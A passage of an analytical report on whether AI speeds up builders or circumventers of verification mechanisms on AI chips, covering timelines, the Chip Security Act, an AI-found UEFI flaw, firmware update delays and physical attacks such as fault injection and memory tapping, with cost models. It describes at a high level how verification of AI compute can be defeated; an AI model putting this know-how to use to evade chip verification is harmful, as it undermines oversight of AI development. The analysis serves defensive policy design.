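new time = *T*(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to programs that can use several processors for only part of their work. However large *s* becomes, the new time never falls below (1 − *f*)*T*.

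The durations in these three examples are illustrative, as is a tenfold speed-up of the steps AI can shorten. A new chip with verification built in takes 48 months, and AI can shorten 18 months of that work, mainly circuit design, firmware and simulated testing. An attack takes 12 months, and AI can shorten all but two of them, one spent obtaining a chip and one spreading the attack. A firmware-only mechanism for existing chips also takes 12 months, of which AI can shorten nine.

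| Project | Months without AI | Months AI can shorten | Months with tenfold AI | Overall speed-up | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip | 48 | 18 | 31.8 | 1.5 times | 30 |
| Firmware-only mechanism | 12 | 9 | 3.9 | 3.1 times | 3 |
| Attack | 12 | 10 | 3 | 4 times | 2 |

If AI does its part of the work ten times as fast, the attack takes a quarter of the time, while the new chip is finished only one and a half times as fast. Better AI widens the difference. Raising the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold cuts the attack from 3 months to 2.1 (30%) and the new chip from 31.8 months to 30.2 (5%). A builder who chooses a firmware-only mechanism nearly keeps pace with the attacker.

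In a simple model of repeated releases, every new release closes the old hole but contains another, the circumventer starts work on the day of release and always succeeds, and the builder begins the next release immediately. If each release is a new chip, then without AI the circumventer has a working attack for 36 of every 48 months, or 75% of the time. With tenfold AI on both sides, that rises to 28.8 of every 31.8 months, or 91%. If each release is firmware, the share rises from zero to 23%. The circumventer gains from AI in both cases, but the builder is still far better off with firmware releases. Later firmware releases should also take less work than the first, and if the builder could issue one every three months, the attacks in this model would always arrive too late.

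The builder's choice also affects how much AI helps the circumventer. Suppose the new chip resists firmware attacks well enough that the circumventer has to attack the hardware. The attack might still take 12 months without AI, but AI can shorten only four of them, so the total falls to 8.4 months instead of 3. This 1.4-times speed-up is slightly less than the builder's 1.5. The circumventer has a working attack for 74% of the time, almost the same as without AI. In this case the symmetry argument is roughly right about speed, because both sides have to wait for physical work.

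A builder can avoid falling behind by keeping the mechanism in software, where AI speeds up repairs about as much as attacks, or by leaving no weakness that software alone can exploit. FlexHEG is an attempt to do both, with updatable rules inside a fixed enclosure. The dangerous case is a chip that is slow to change and has a flaw that the circumventer can exploit through software but the builder can't repair.

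The formula assumes that steps follow one another, but teams often write firmware while they wait for the first chips. Finishing that firmware early saves no time overall if the chips arrive no sooner.

It also ignores mistakes, which AI can help the builder avoid. If engineers find a serious flaw in the first chips, they may need another production run. Suppose this happens in 40% of projects and adds eight months. If AI design checks cut the chance to 10%, they would save an average of 2.4 months per project, all of it physical work that AI could not have sped up. That is more than the 1.8 months the builder would gain if AI made the thinking work instant instead of ten times faster.

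### How long builders expect to need

The 48 months in the example is within the range of published estimates. In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart give rough times for designing and implementing each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Operating licences in the firmware of current chips | 1–3 years |
| Location checks by signal timing | 2–4 years |
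| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG | 2–5 years |

The range for tamper-proof chips is wide, probably because the term covers very different projects. Some designs can be fitted around chips already in use, given temporary physical access, while others require replacing the chips. Scher and Thiergart think one version of FlexHEG could be ready in under two years, after which inspectors could fit it to existing chips. The choice between retrofitting old chips and waiting for new ones therefore changes the timeline by years, even without help from AI.

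Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures, which they call preliminary and quick. The figures also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they describe as very optimistic. With that much support, most of the time goes on technical research, which is the part AI can shorten. If three-quarters of the work on FlexHEG were research that AI made ten times faster, two to five years would become roughly 8 to 20 months. With ordinary politics, governments would first have to agree that they wanted the mechanism, and AI would not shorten that negotiation.

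AI could also make up for a shortage of people. Scher and Thiergart rate both FlexHEG and tamper-proof chips as "medium" in feasibility, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. At the upper end, that is four years' work for the roughly 50 people IFP counts in technical AI verification. More funding could fix the shortage, but training a specialist takes years, while a capable model can be put to work immediately.

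### The Chip Security Act's timetable

American law may soon set deadlines for part of this work. The Chip Security Act would make the Department of Commerce require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they should not. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved it 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of its sponsor, Bill Huizenga.

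Supporters of the Chip Security Act now hope to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures to that bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, includes the Act among these measures and says that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the defence bill was expected to be published within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good, but in early December it was not yet law.

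The final wording may differ from the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June. If that version became law at the end of December 2026, its latest dates would be:

| Step | Deadline after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, and mechanisms required on exports | 1 year | December 2027 |
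| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms, if the department wants one | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Officials spend much of the first year consulting the public, the industry and other departments. AI might help them read the responses, but it doesn't shorten the time people need to give them. The requirement due after one year also covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Read literally, this excludes anything AI helps engineers invent during 2027 from what the department must demand that December.

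The timetable in the Chip Security Act has grown longer as the bill has moved through Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original bill with the version that the committee passed in March 2026. The main deadline went from 180 days to a year, and the time allowed for assessing stronger mechanisms went from one year to two. The department was originally required to mandate those mechanisms, but now it may choose whether to do so. Rehman, who has no legal training, blames industry pressure for the changes. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that the main deadline had already changed by July 2025. The deadlines are upper limits, as Rehman points out, so the department could move faster.

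The bill favours mechanisms that AI can help builders produce quickly. It accepts inspections, declarations by trusted companies and location checks based on signal timing. It does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. It also does not direct the department to require a "kill switch", so the operating licences described earlier are outside its aims. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

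### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Much of the argument over the bill has been about whether the technology exists. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the opposite in technical discussions, though never in writing. He gave this account in an interview with MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America, which adds that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

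Nvidia's later actions support Foster. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays.

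Nvidia went from announcing its location-verification tool to requiring it for some customers in less than a year, without anyone having to replace a chip. Scher and Thiergart had allowed two to four years for location checks by signal timing, but the comparison favours Nvidia because they had in mind attackers with the resources of a state, who might extract a chip's secret key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the requirement had no start date and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the same town.

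The timeline also suggests that little of the delay was technical. The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the technology existed. Nineteen months later Congress had still not passed the bill, which would allow another year before the requirement began. If the sponsors were right, AI that made the engineering instantaneous would have brought the date forward very little.

Someone trying to defeat chip verification faces no such delay. Congress spent those 19 months publicly debating which methods the law might require, and anyone planning to defeat those methods could have started work at any point.

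### Finishing faster or finding more flaws

A mechanism that is ready early may be too weak to help. Scher and Thiergart think operating licences in the firmware of current chips are very unlikely to withstand attack by a state, although security cameras or other ways of detecting tampering might make up for that. An early attack may also be useless if the circumventer can't repeat or hide it.

The builder can start looking for flaws before anyone outside has the product, while an attacker usually has to wait for a chip or a copy of the firmware. Once the chip is on sale, the advantage shifts to the attacker, who can keep trying for as long as the chip remains in use.

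How the builder uses the time AI saves may matter more than how much time it saves. In the earlier pool of 100 flaws, the builder finds 30 in a year without AI. With tenfold help, the builder could find 30 in about five weeks and release the product early with the other 70 still in it. If the builder then stopped looking, a circumventer who spent the following year searching with the same AI would find 26% of the 70, or about 18 usable flaws. If the builder instead kept to the original schedule and searched with AI for the whole year, the circumventer could expect only 0.7 usable flaws, as in the earlier table.

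The deadlines in Huizenga's text encourage releasing a mechanism quickly. The department must require one within a year of the Act becoming law, but its estimate of what it would cost to defeat such mechanisms at scale is not due until a year after that.

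## Who gains more when AI searches firmware for flaws?

People who build chip verification and people who try to defeat it do the most similar work in firmware, because both search the same low-level code for the same mistakes. In 2026, AI at two companies found a serious flaw that people had missed for 18 years in code that most of the world's servers use to start up. Both companies reported it, so much of what happened next is on record, including how long the fix took to reach machines in use.

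### The flaw in EDK II

UEFI firmware is the first software that a server's main processor runs when the server powers on. Most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, a free code base maintained by the open-source project TianoCore. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that the flaw let an attacker run code on a server before the operating system loaded, if the attacker could reach the server over the network while it was starting. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity at 9.5 out of 10.

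The mistake dates from April 2008. Maintainers have since revised the code four times, auditors have reviewed it, and automated testing projects have targeted it, according to Anthropic's account as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*. In January 2024, Quarkslab's *PixieFAIL* described nine other flaws in EDK II's network code, but the testing that followed missed this one, as Kershaw (2026) notes in *This Week In Security*. The network code has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it first among its unmaintained packages in need of attention.

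Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach them before an engineer sees them. In a laboratory, the team then used the flaw to boot an unsigned operating system on a machine with secure boot switched on.

An internal research model described in Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) made the second discovery in early September. According to The Hacker News, the model worked from the code alone, without crash records or testing tools to guide it. It also wrote a fix, tests for the fix, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked this work before the fix went to the maintainers.

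The people who found the flaw had arranged to keep it secret until January 2027. That plan failed when AMI, which makes firmware for many servers, published a description of the flaw along with a fix, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The mistake enters the code |
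| May 2026 | Google's AI finds it |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic's AI finds it |
| September 2026 | AMI posts a repair in public |
| 15 October 2026 | EDK II adopts the repair |
| 22 October 2026 | TianoCore publishes a warning |
| 11–13 November 2026 | HPE builds repaired firmware for several server lines |
| January 2027 | Original date for making the flaw public |

In early December many servers still had no update. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that Supermicro was releasing fixed firmware model by model, and provided it for many older boards only on request. Nobody had reported a real-world attack, although three public code repositories reportedly contained attack code.

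EDK II runs on the server's main processor, while an AI chip has its own firmware, root of trust and keys, so bypassing the server's secure boot doesn't by itself let an owner forge a report that the AI chip signs. But it would undermine monitoring software that runs on the server. Servers also contain other weak firmware. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in the small controllers that administrators use to manage servers remotely. The affected makers included HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Huawei.

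EDK II's source code is public, but chip makers keep much of their firmware closed. Closed code gives the builder an advantage, because the builder's AI can read the source code while the circumventer's has to work from the finished program. That advantage may not last. The security firm Bishop Fox describes an encrypted firmware format from the network company SonicWall that resisted casual inspection for years, until a senior Bishop Fox researcher worked it out by hand. Closed code also keeps out people who would help, whereas Google and Anthropic could examine EDK II for TianoCore because its code is public.

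### Finding the same flaw twice

If a circumventer, rather than Google, had found the EDK II flaw in May, Anthropic's model would still have found it independently about four months later, and the circumventer's secret would have begun to lose its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that overlapping searches favour defence, and in this case two different AI systems found the same flaw. A builder who searches thoroughly removes flaws that circumventers already know about, even without knowing who those circumventers are. According to ThreatRoundup, TianoCore's maintainers have concluded that hiding a flaw gains little when somebody else's AI can easily find it again.

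This works only if the second finder reports the flaw. Google and Anthropic did, but both are AI developers that a verification scheme would have to check. A developer that wanted to cheat could run the same search on the firmware of its own chips and keep any flaws it found secret.

One shared discovery is also poor evidence of how often AI systems find the same flaws. To judge that, one would need to know how many flaws in the same code each company's AI found and the other's missed. A verifier could measure this by giving the same firmware to two teams and counting the overlap, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the teams find *m* and *n* flaws, with *k* in common, the total is roughly

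*mn*/*k*.

If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 30 and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 6 = 100. Together the teams have found 44, so about 56 remain.

The estimate assumes the teams search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose the true total is still 100 but the overlap is 12. The formula then gives 50. The teams have found 38 between them, so the verifier would expect 12 more flaws when 62 remain. The two teams should use different models and methods, and one should preferably include people who distrust AI's results. The estimate can't account for flaws that neither team can detect, but it would give a verifier some warning that a mechanism still had many flaws.

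### Finding, exploiting and repairing

Finding firmware flaws helps both the builder and the attacker, while repairing them helps only the builder. Exploiting them mostly helps the attacker, although a builder may do it to decide which repairs are urgent. AI has improved at all three, but apparently at different rates.

There is plenty of evidence that AI can find software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in early 2026, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser over two weeks, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*. In *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini recounts finding several remotely exploitable flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini had never found one before using AI. *$ cat bugs.txt*, the security firm Calif's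 list of its AI-assisted research, includes a 37-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

Ben Asher and colleagues separately tested whether Claude could exploit the Firefox flaws it had found, and it wrote a working attack for one of them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described that newer model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic responded by launching Project Glasswing, an effort to use the model to secure critical software.

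The evidence on repair is more mixed. Anthropic's model produced nearly everything TianoCore needed to repair EDK II, though people still checked the work. But a participant on a podcast from Eclypsium, a firmware security company, argued that AI may speed up finding flaws more than fixing them. False alarms are part of the problem. *AI slop "Combined chain advisory"* (Solar Designer, 2026) describes a report of a secure boot bypass that a researcher, possibly with an AI assistant, sent to Red Hat's security team and others in June 2026. After some discussion, the reported issue appeared irrelevant to security.

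A maintainer has to check such reports by hand, while a circumventer can discard a false lead by trying it on a chip. Builders can reduce this work by testing AI's findings automatically before a person reads them, as Google's system does. They can also remove many flaws without finding each one, by rewriting vulnerable components in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory-handling errors. The EDK II flaw was an error of this kind, and Calif has been replacing vulnerable components with Rust versions.

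### From repair to installation

Anthropic estimates that critical repairs to UEFI firmware take 6 to 12 months or more to reach machines in use, according to ThreatRoundup. If a circumventer had found the EDK II flaw in May 2026 and the repair took that long from its adoption in October, the flaw would have stayed useful on a typical server for 11 to 17 months. Only the first four of those months would have passed before Anthropic's model also found the flaw. If the model had found it on the same day as the circumventer and the later steps had taken just as long, the flaw would still have been useful for 7 to 13 months.

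Makers cause some of the delay because they have to adapt a repair to each model and test it. This need not take long, as HPE had repaired builds about four weeks after EDK II adopted the repair. The rest of the delay depends largely on owners. Microsoft warns that secure boot updates are especially complex because the start-up process combines parts from different manufacturers, and that a bad update can leave a device unusable. Makers also bundle repairs into large updates, according to Eclypsium's podcast. An owner who wants one repair may also get changed settings and compatibility problems, and has to test for both.

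Makers responded to another secure boot flaw at very different speeds. Sarvepalli (2026), writing for CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of flaws, records that the centre notified makers on 8 April 2026. AMI replied the next day. CERT/CC quotes GIGABYTE as planning to release its update before 14 July, and Cisco's statement is dated 7 September, five months after the notice. Responses can be much faster for ordinary software. SANS, a security training organisation, cites two software flaws from June 2026 for which the US government set a three-day deadline.

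Some machines never get the repair. In Sarvepalli (2026), a notice about another way around secure boot, AMD says that the products in question are past the end of their security support. Binarly (2024) describes a similar reply from Intel about a server with a flaw almost six years old. Kershaw reports that the security researcher HD Moore expects the EDK II flaw to survive indefinitely in unsupported systems. Plumb (2026) reports that researchers found more than 36,000 server controllers on the open internet with a well-known flaw that was 13 years old.

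Publishing a repair also reveals where the flaw was. Kershaw says AI tools have cut the time between publication of a flaw's details and a working attack to hours. Someone using AI to defeat verification may therefore be able to exploit flaws the builder found until the repairs are installed on the chips.

This can reverse the effect of giving both sides the same help. In the earlier pool of 100 flaws, repairs arrived immediately and no new flaws appeared. Suppose instead that updates introduce *n* new flaws a year. The builder finds each one at a rate *b* per year and the circumventer at a rate *c*. Once the builder finds a flaw and publishes the repair, the repair takes *D* years to reach the chips, and the circumventer can exploit the flaw in the meantime. At any moment, the circumventer can then expect to have

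*n* × [*c* / (*b*(*b* + *c*)) + *D*]

usable flaws. The first term covers flaws that only the circumventer has found. The second covers flaws that everyone knows about while the repairs are still on their way. Tenfold AI multiplies *b* and *c* by 10, which cuts the first term to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged.

In the table, *n* is 10. Without AI, the builder finds 30% of the flaws in a year and the circumventer finds 3%, so *b* is about 0.36 and *c* is about 0.03. The column without AI also assumes that the circumventer needs four months to turn a published repair into an attack, except for the roughly 8% of flaws they had already found. With AI, this takes almost no time.

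| Time for repairs to reach the chips | Usable flaws without AI | Usable flaws with tenfold AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 month | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 9 months | 6.6 | 7.7 |

With these numbers, AI helps the builder if repairs reach the chips within about 11 weeks and helps the circumventer if they take longer. Anthropic estimates that repairs to server firmware take six to twelve months, so AI would help the circumventer there. The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that people without AI need four months to exploit a published flaw. If they could exploit it immediately, AI would help the builder at any delay, though only slightly at nine months. All of these figures are guesses, but the repair delay is the one a verifier can most easily change.

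### Owners who do not want the update

Most owners put off updates because they are inconvenient, but a circumventer does so to keep a valuable flaw and may never install the repair if nothing compels it. The circumventer also has an easier task than an ordinary attacker. An outsider who wants to use the EDK II flaw has to know which firmware a server runs and reach it during the short time it is starting, while the server's owner controls both the firmware and when the server starts.

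Rollback protection doesn't solve this problem, because an owner who never installs the new release has nothing to roll back.

The verifier could instead require each chip to include its firmware version in its signed reports, and reject reports from any chip still running a flawed version after a deadline. The owner could still refuse the update, but couldn't hide the refusal. This works only if the code that records the version runs before the flawed code and can't be altered by it. If the flaw is in the part that writes the report, an owner might keep the old firmware and report the new version. The simplest safeguard is to have the small piece of read-only code that starts first record the version, though a mistake in that code would be permanent.

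Operating licences would put more pressure on the owner to install updates. If a chip needs a new licence every 30 days and the regulator issues one only for repaired firmware, an owner who refuses the update loses the use of the chip within about a month. But a flaw in the licence check would let the owner ignore both the licence and the update. The check therefore needs to be separate from the firmware that changes often, as in Petrie's design, which puts it in small blocks of circuitry.

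Even a one-month limit leaves a gap. With tenfold AI, the table gives the circumventer 1.1 usable flaws on average at that delay. If new flaws appear at random, the circumventer would have at least one about 65% of the time. A much smaller mechanism with one new flaw a year instead of ten would cut that to about 10%, so fast updates work best on code that is already small. (The removal of flaws by proof, which would lower the number further, depends on the same thing.)

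Forcing updates creates problems for honest owners. A faulty update could stop a data centre, so they will want time to test it on a few machines first. The party that signs updates could also use one to add a hidden control. A government that distrusted that party would insist on inspecting every release before its companies installed it. Since ordinary software makers can be as slow as Cisco was, adding an inspection by a rival government could easily push the delay past 11 weeks. FlexHEG's rule that several named parties must approve a change also delays updates. The parties could agree in advance on a faster procedure for urgent repairs, but anyone submitting a dishonest update would probably label it urgent to get it through that procedure.

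Advance warning of flaws is another difficulty. Kershaw explains that researchers normally tell makers about a flaw in confidence so that updates are ready when the details become public. Large cloud companies often need early warning too, because they run so many affected machines. Under a verification scheme, however, some of those companies might try to circumvent it, and a confidential warning would tell them about a flaw before a fix existed. The verifier would do better to warn only the people writing the fix and then have every chip install it within days of release.

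Old chips need a separate rule because makers eventually stop supporting them, as AMD and Intel both have. A treaty could oblige makers to keep fixing a chip's flaws for as long as it counts as verified, and then require owners to retire it or accept physical inspections. Otherwise, someone trying to defeat verification could stockpile unsupported chips and wait for AI to find a flaw in them.

A deadline also makes late updates more suspicious. When ordinary owners take 6 to 12 months to update, a circumventer who has waited five months doesn't stand out. If nearly all owners update within a month, the few who don't are worth inspecting.

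## Does AI make physical attacks on chips cheaper?

A firmware attack spreads by copying a file, but a hardware attack usually needs someone to bring equipment to every chip, and a language model can't do that physical work. A builder could therefore limit AI's help to the circumventer by leaving only weaknesses that take physical work to exploit. How well this works depends on how much of an attack is physical handling rather than analysis, and on how many chips the circumventer has to handle.

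### What the attacks involve

Side-channel analysis records a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the data it processes, and can sometimes recover a secret key from them. Fault injection disturbs the chip for an instant, for example with a voltage dip or a laser pulse, to cause an error that helps the attacker, such as skipping a signature check. Memory tapping uses a device between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the data passing between them. A laboratory can also open a chip, photograph its circuits layer by layer and reconstruct the design, often to prepare for another attack.

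| Attack | Work AI can help with | Work AI mostly can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading leaks | Extracting a key from the recordings | Reaching the chip and recording it |
| Inducing faults | Choosing which settings to try next | Setting up the bench, preparing the chip, making each attempt |
| Tapping memory | Designing the device, analysing the data | Installing the device in each server |
| Opening and imaging | Recognising circuits and working out what they do | Removing layers, running the microscope |

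The division isn't clean, because better analysis can mean fewer recordings or fewer failed attempts, and so less time at the bench.

### Fixed costs and costs per chip

Suppose it costs *F* to develop an attack and *c* to carry it out on each chip. Attacking *n* chips then costs

*C*(*n*) = *F* + *cn*.

AI mainly reduces *F*, which covers the months that experts spend studying the chip and trying ideas that fail. As an illustration, an attack on 10,000 chips might cost $10 million to develop without AI and $1 million with it. The costs per chip in the table are also illustrative.

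| Cost per chip | Total without AI | Total with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10.1 million | $1.1 million | 89% |
| $800 | $18 million | $9 million | 50% |
| $20,000 | $210 million | $201 million | 4% |

AI saves the circumventer $9 million in every row, but that is a small share of the total when the attack costs $20,000 a chip. Even if AI made the research free, the attack would still cost $200 million. A design that forces the circumventer to work on each chip therefore limits how much AI helps, without requiring the builder to stay ahead of anyone's AI models.

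The protection is weaker against small attacks. Compromising 50 chips at $20,000 each would cost $11 million in total without AI and $2 million with it, so many more organisations could afford the attack with AI. That is tolerable for a verifier who cares about thousands of chips running for months, but not for one whose whole system fails when an attacker extracts the secret from one chip.

### Fewer measurements and fewer attempts

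AI can also reduce *c*, at least for leaks and faults. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes the usual power attack as measurement with an oscilloscope followed by statistical analysis. Deep learning needs far fewer recordings than older statistical methods, which often needed a very large number. In their 2025 review of the field, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek report that the best methods can break multiple targets with a single recording from the chip under attack. An attacker usually has to train the model first on recordings from a similar chip whose keys they know, but they only do this once, and they then spend much less time with each chip.

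Fault injection has seen a similar improvement. Only a few combinations of timing and strength produce a useful fault, and finding one can take thousands of attempts on real hardware. In *GlitchLab*, Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) tested two search methods that learn from each attempt, including the failures. They work for Keysight, which makes test equipment, and they ran the trials on three boards of the same model. On two of their three tasks, the new methods needed between 2 and 85 times fewer attempts than established ones. On a password check, the established methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts, while both new ones succeeded. After finding a fault, one new method reproduced it 7 to 21 times as often as the other. For an attack on a whole fleet, reproducing a fault reliably matters more than finding it quickly.

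These results weaken the claim that AI helps only with thinking. But Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a working bench, access to the board and a way to disturb the chip's power supply. On an unfamiliar AI accelerator, getting these in place could be most of the work.

AI can do much more when software can take the measurements. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for information that iPhones leak to ordinary apps. The agents found 39 new ways to measure such leaks, proposing each one and then testing whether it worked. The researchers left out power and electromagnetic leaks, which someone has to attach a probe to measure. They say these leaks would need new measurement methods and new checks.

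### Raspberry Pi's open contest

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, has been unusually open in testing how much effort such attacks take. In August 2024 it launched the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller with secure boot and circuits to detect voltage faults, and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from it within a month. Nobody succeeded. The company then doubled the prize, extended the deadline to the end of the year and received four valid entries, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. All four needed physical access to the chip. One winner, Marius Muench, said his project took several months and hit many dead ends.

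Another winner, Kévin Courdesses, built a laser system at home. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) cites it as an example of systems that have brought the cost of such equipment below €1,000. A team from the security company IOActive read the chip's memory with a focused ion beam. Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025) notes that this method isn't cheap. Raspberry Pi paid all four entrants in full and lowered its estimate of the cost of a laser attack.

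It then released a revised chip that addressed several of the findings. In September 2026 the security laboratory Ledger Donjon recovered a secret from the revised version, again with a laser. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory equipment at about $250,000 and says the attack requires destructive preparation of the chip. The laboratory used the equipment it had, and somebody may repeat the result for less, so the figure does not show that the revision made attacks 250 times as expensive.

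Still, the figure of $250,000 for a bench is useful for estimating what such an attack would cost across a fleet of AI chips. Suppose each bench can process one chip every two days. In 250 working days it handles 125 chips, so processing 10,000 chips in a year takes 80 benches, or $20 million of equipment. That is $2,000 a chip. If each bench needs two people at $150,000 a year, wages add $2,400 a chip. If preparation ruins one chip for every five it compromises, and a chip costs $30,000, losses add $6,000. The total is a little over $10,000 a chip, and the circumventer also has to keep 160 people quiet. AI could reduce the number of ruined chips or let cheaper staff do the work, but it would have to improve several steps together to make much difference.

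Raspberry Pi's next contest tested how well a builder can protect a chip against leaks. At the end of July 2025, the company offered $20,000 for an attack that used power measurements to recover the key protecting the RP2350's firmware. The chip splits sensitive values into random parts and shuffles the order of its operations, so that an attacker learns as little as possible from a recording. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that no one had won after almost six months. The company turned off the shuffling to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The lack of an early winner is encouraging but weak evidence, because $20,000 is not much for months of specialist work, and a state would have more reason to try.

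### Forged reports for under $1,000

The 2025 attacks on confidential computing cost much less per chip. In a confidential-computing server, the main processor encrypts the data it keeps in memory. Three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, defeated this protection by tapping the memory. According to Intel (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM affected one generation of its server processors, which use an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the attack to newer memory and three later product lines.

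The TEE.fail attack used less than $1,000 of equipment, which hobbyists can buy second-hand, to extract attestation keys from servers that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With those keys, an attacker could pass the attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing while running the work on a GPU outside its protection. *πCreds* (2026), which proposes a privacy system built on the same hardware, concedes that extracting such a key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". The stolen keys belonged to the server's main processor rather than to the Nvidia chip, so the attack would affect a verifier who also trusted reports from the server, but not one who relied only on the AI chip's own key.

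The makers do not promise that their products will withstand attacks like these. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. That is defensible for cloud computing, but in chip verification the owner of the servers is the suspected attacker. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a proper fix requires new encryption hardware inside the processor. As of 2026, waiting for such a fix is unrealistic. An earlier Intel product resisted this class of attack, but it is no longer available, partly because the protection slowed it down.

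*TEE Anchor* also points out that an attacker has to install a device on each machine. In a large data centre, that may be a small obstacle. Suppose a technician earns $40 an hour and needs two hours for a server that holds eight AI chips. Labour then costs $10 a chip, and the technician can move the same device from server to server. One person could cover 10,000 chips in 2,500 hours, a little over a year of work. Although this attack is physical, it belongs in the cheapest row of the earlier table, where AI saves 89%.

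So the time an attacker must spend on each chip matters more than whether the attack is physical. Server memory sits in sockets so that technicians can replace it easily, which also gives attackers easy access. Leading AI chips keep their own memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap it. A builder who wants a high *c* should put everything that security depends on inside the package.

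### From photographs to a readable design

Physically reverse engineering a chip is slow and expensive. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. A laboratory strips the chip layer by layer, takes thousands of overlapping electron-microscope images, joins them up and identifies the wires and transistors. The result is a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, and getting a perfect result takes several copies of the chip because some preparation mistakes can't be undone.

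Machine learning has helped with the images, but less than one might expect. A model trained on pictures of one chip often does badly on another, because materials, shapes and image quality vary. Labelling images by hand is slow, and companies rarely release real ones for training. Karadağ and colleagues expect people to keep correcting the output by hand. They also found that most published work deals with chips whose smallest features are between 180 and 28 nanometres, sizes that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four of the papers cover the transistor type that followed, and none covers the newest type. Government laboratories are probably well ahead of the published work, since they are among the few that can afford the equipment and they have little reason to publish.

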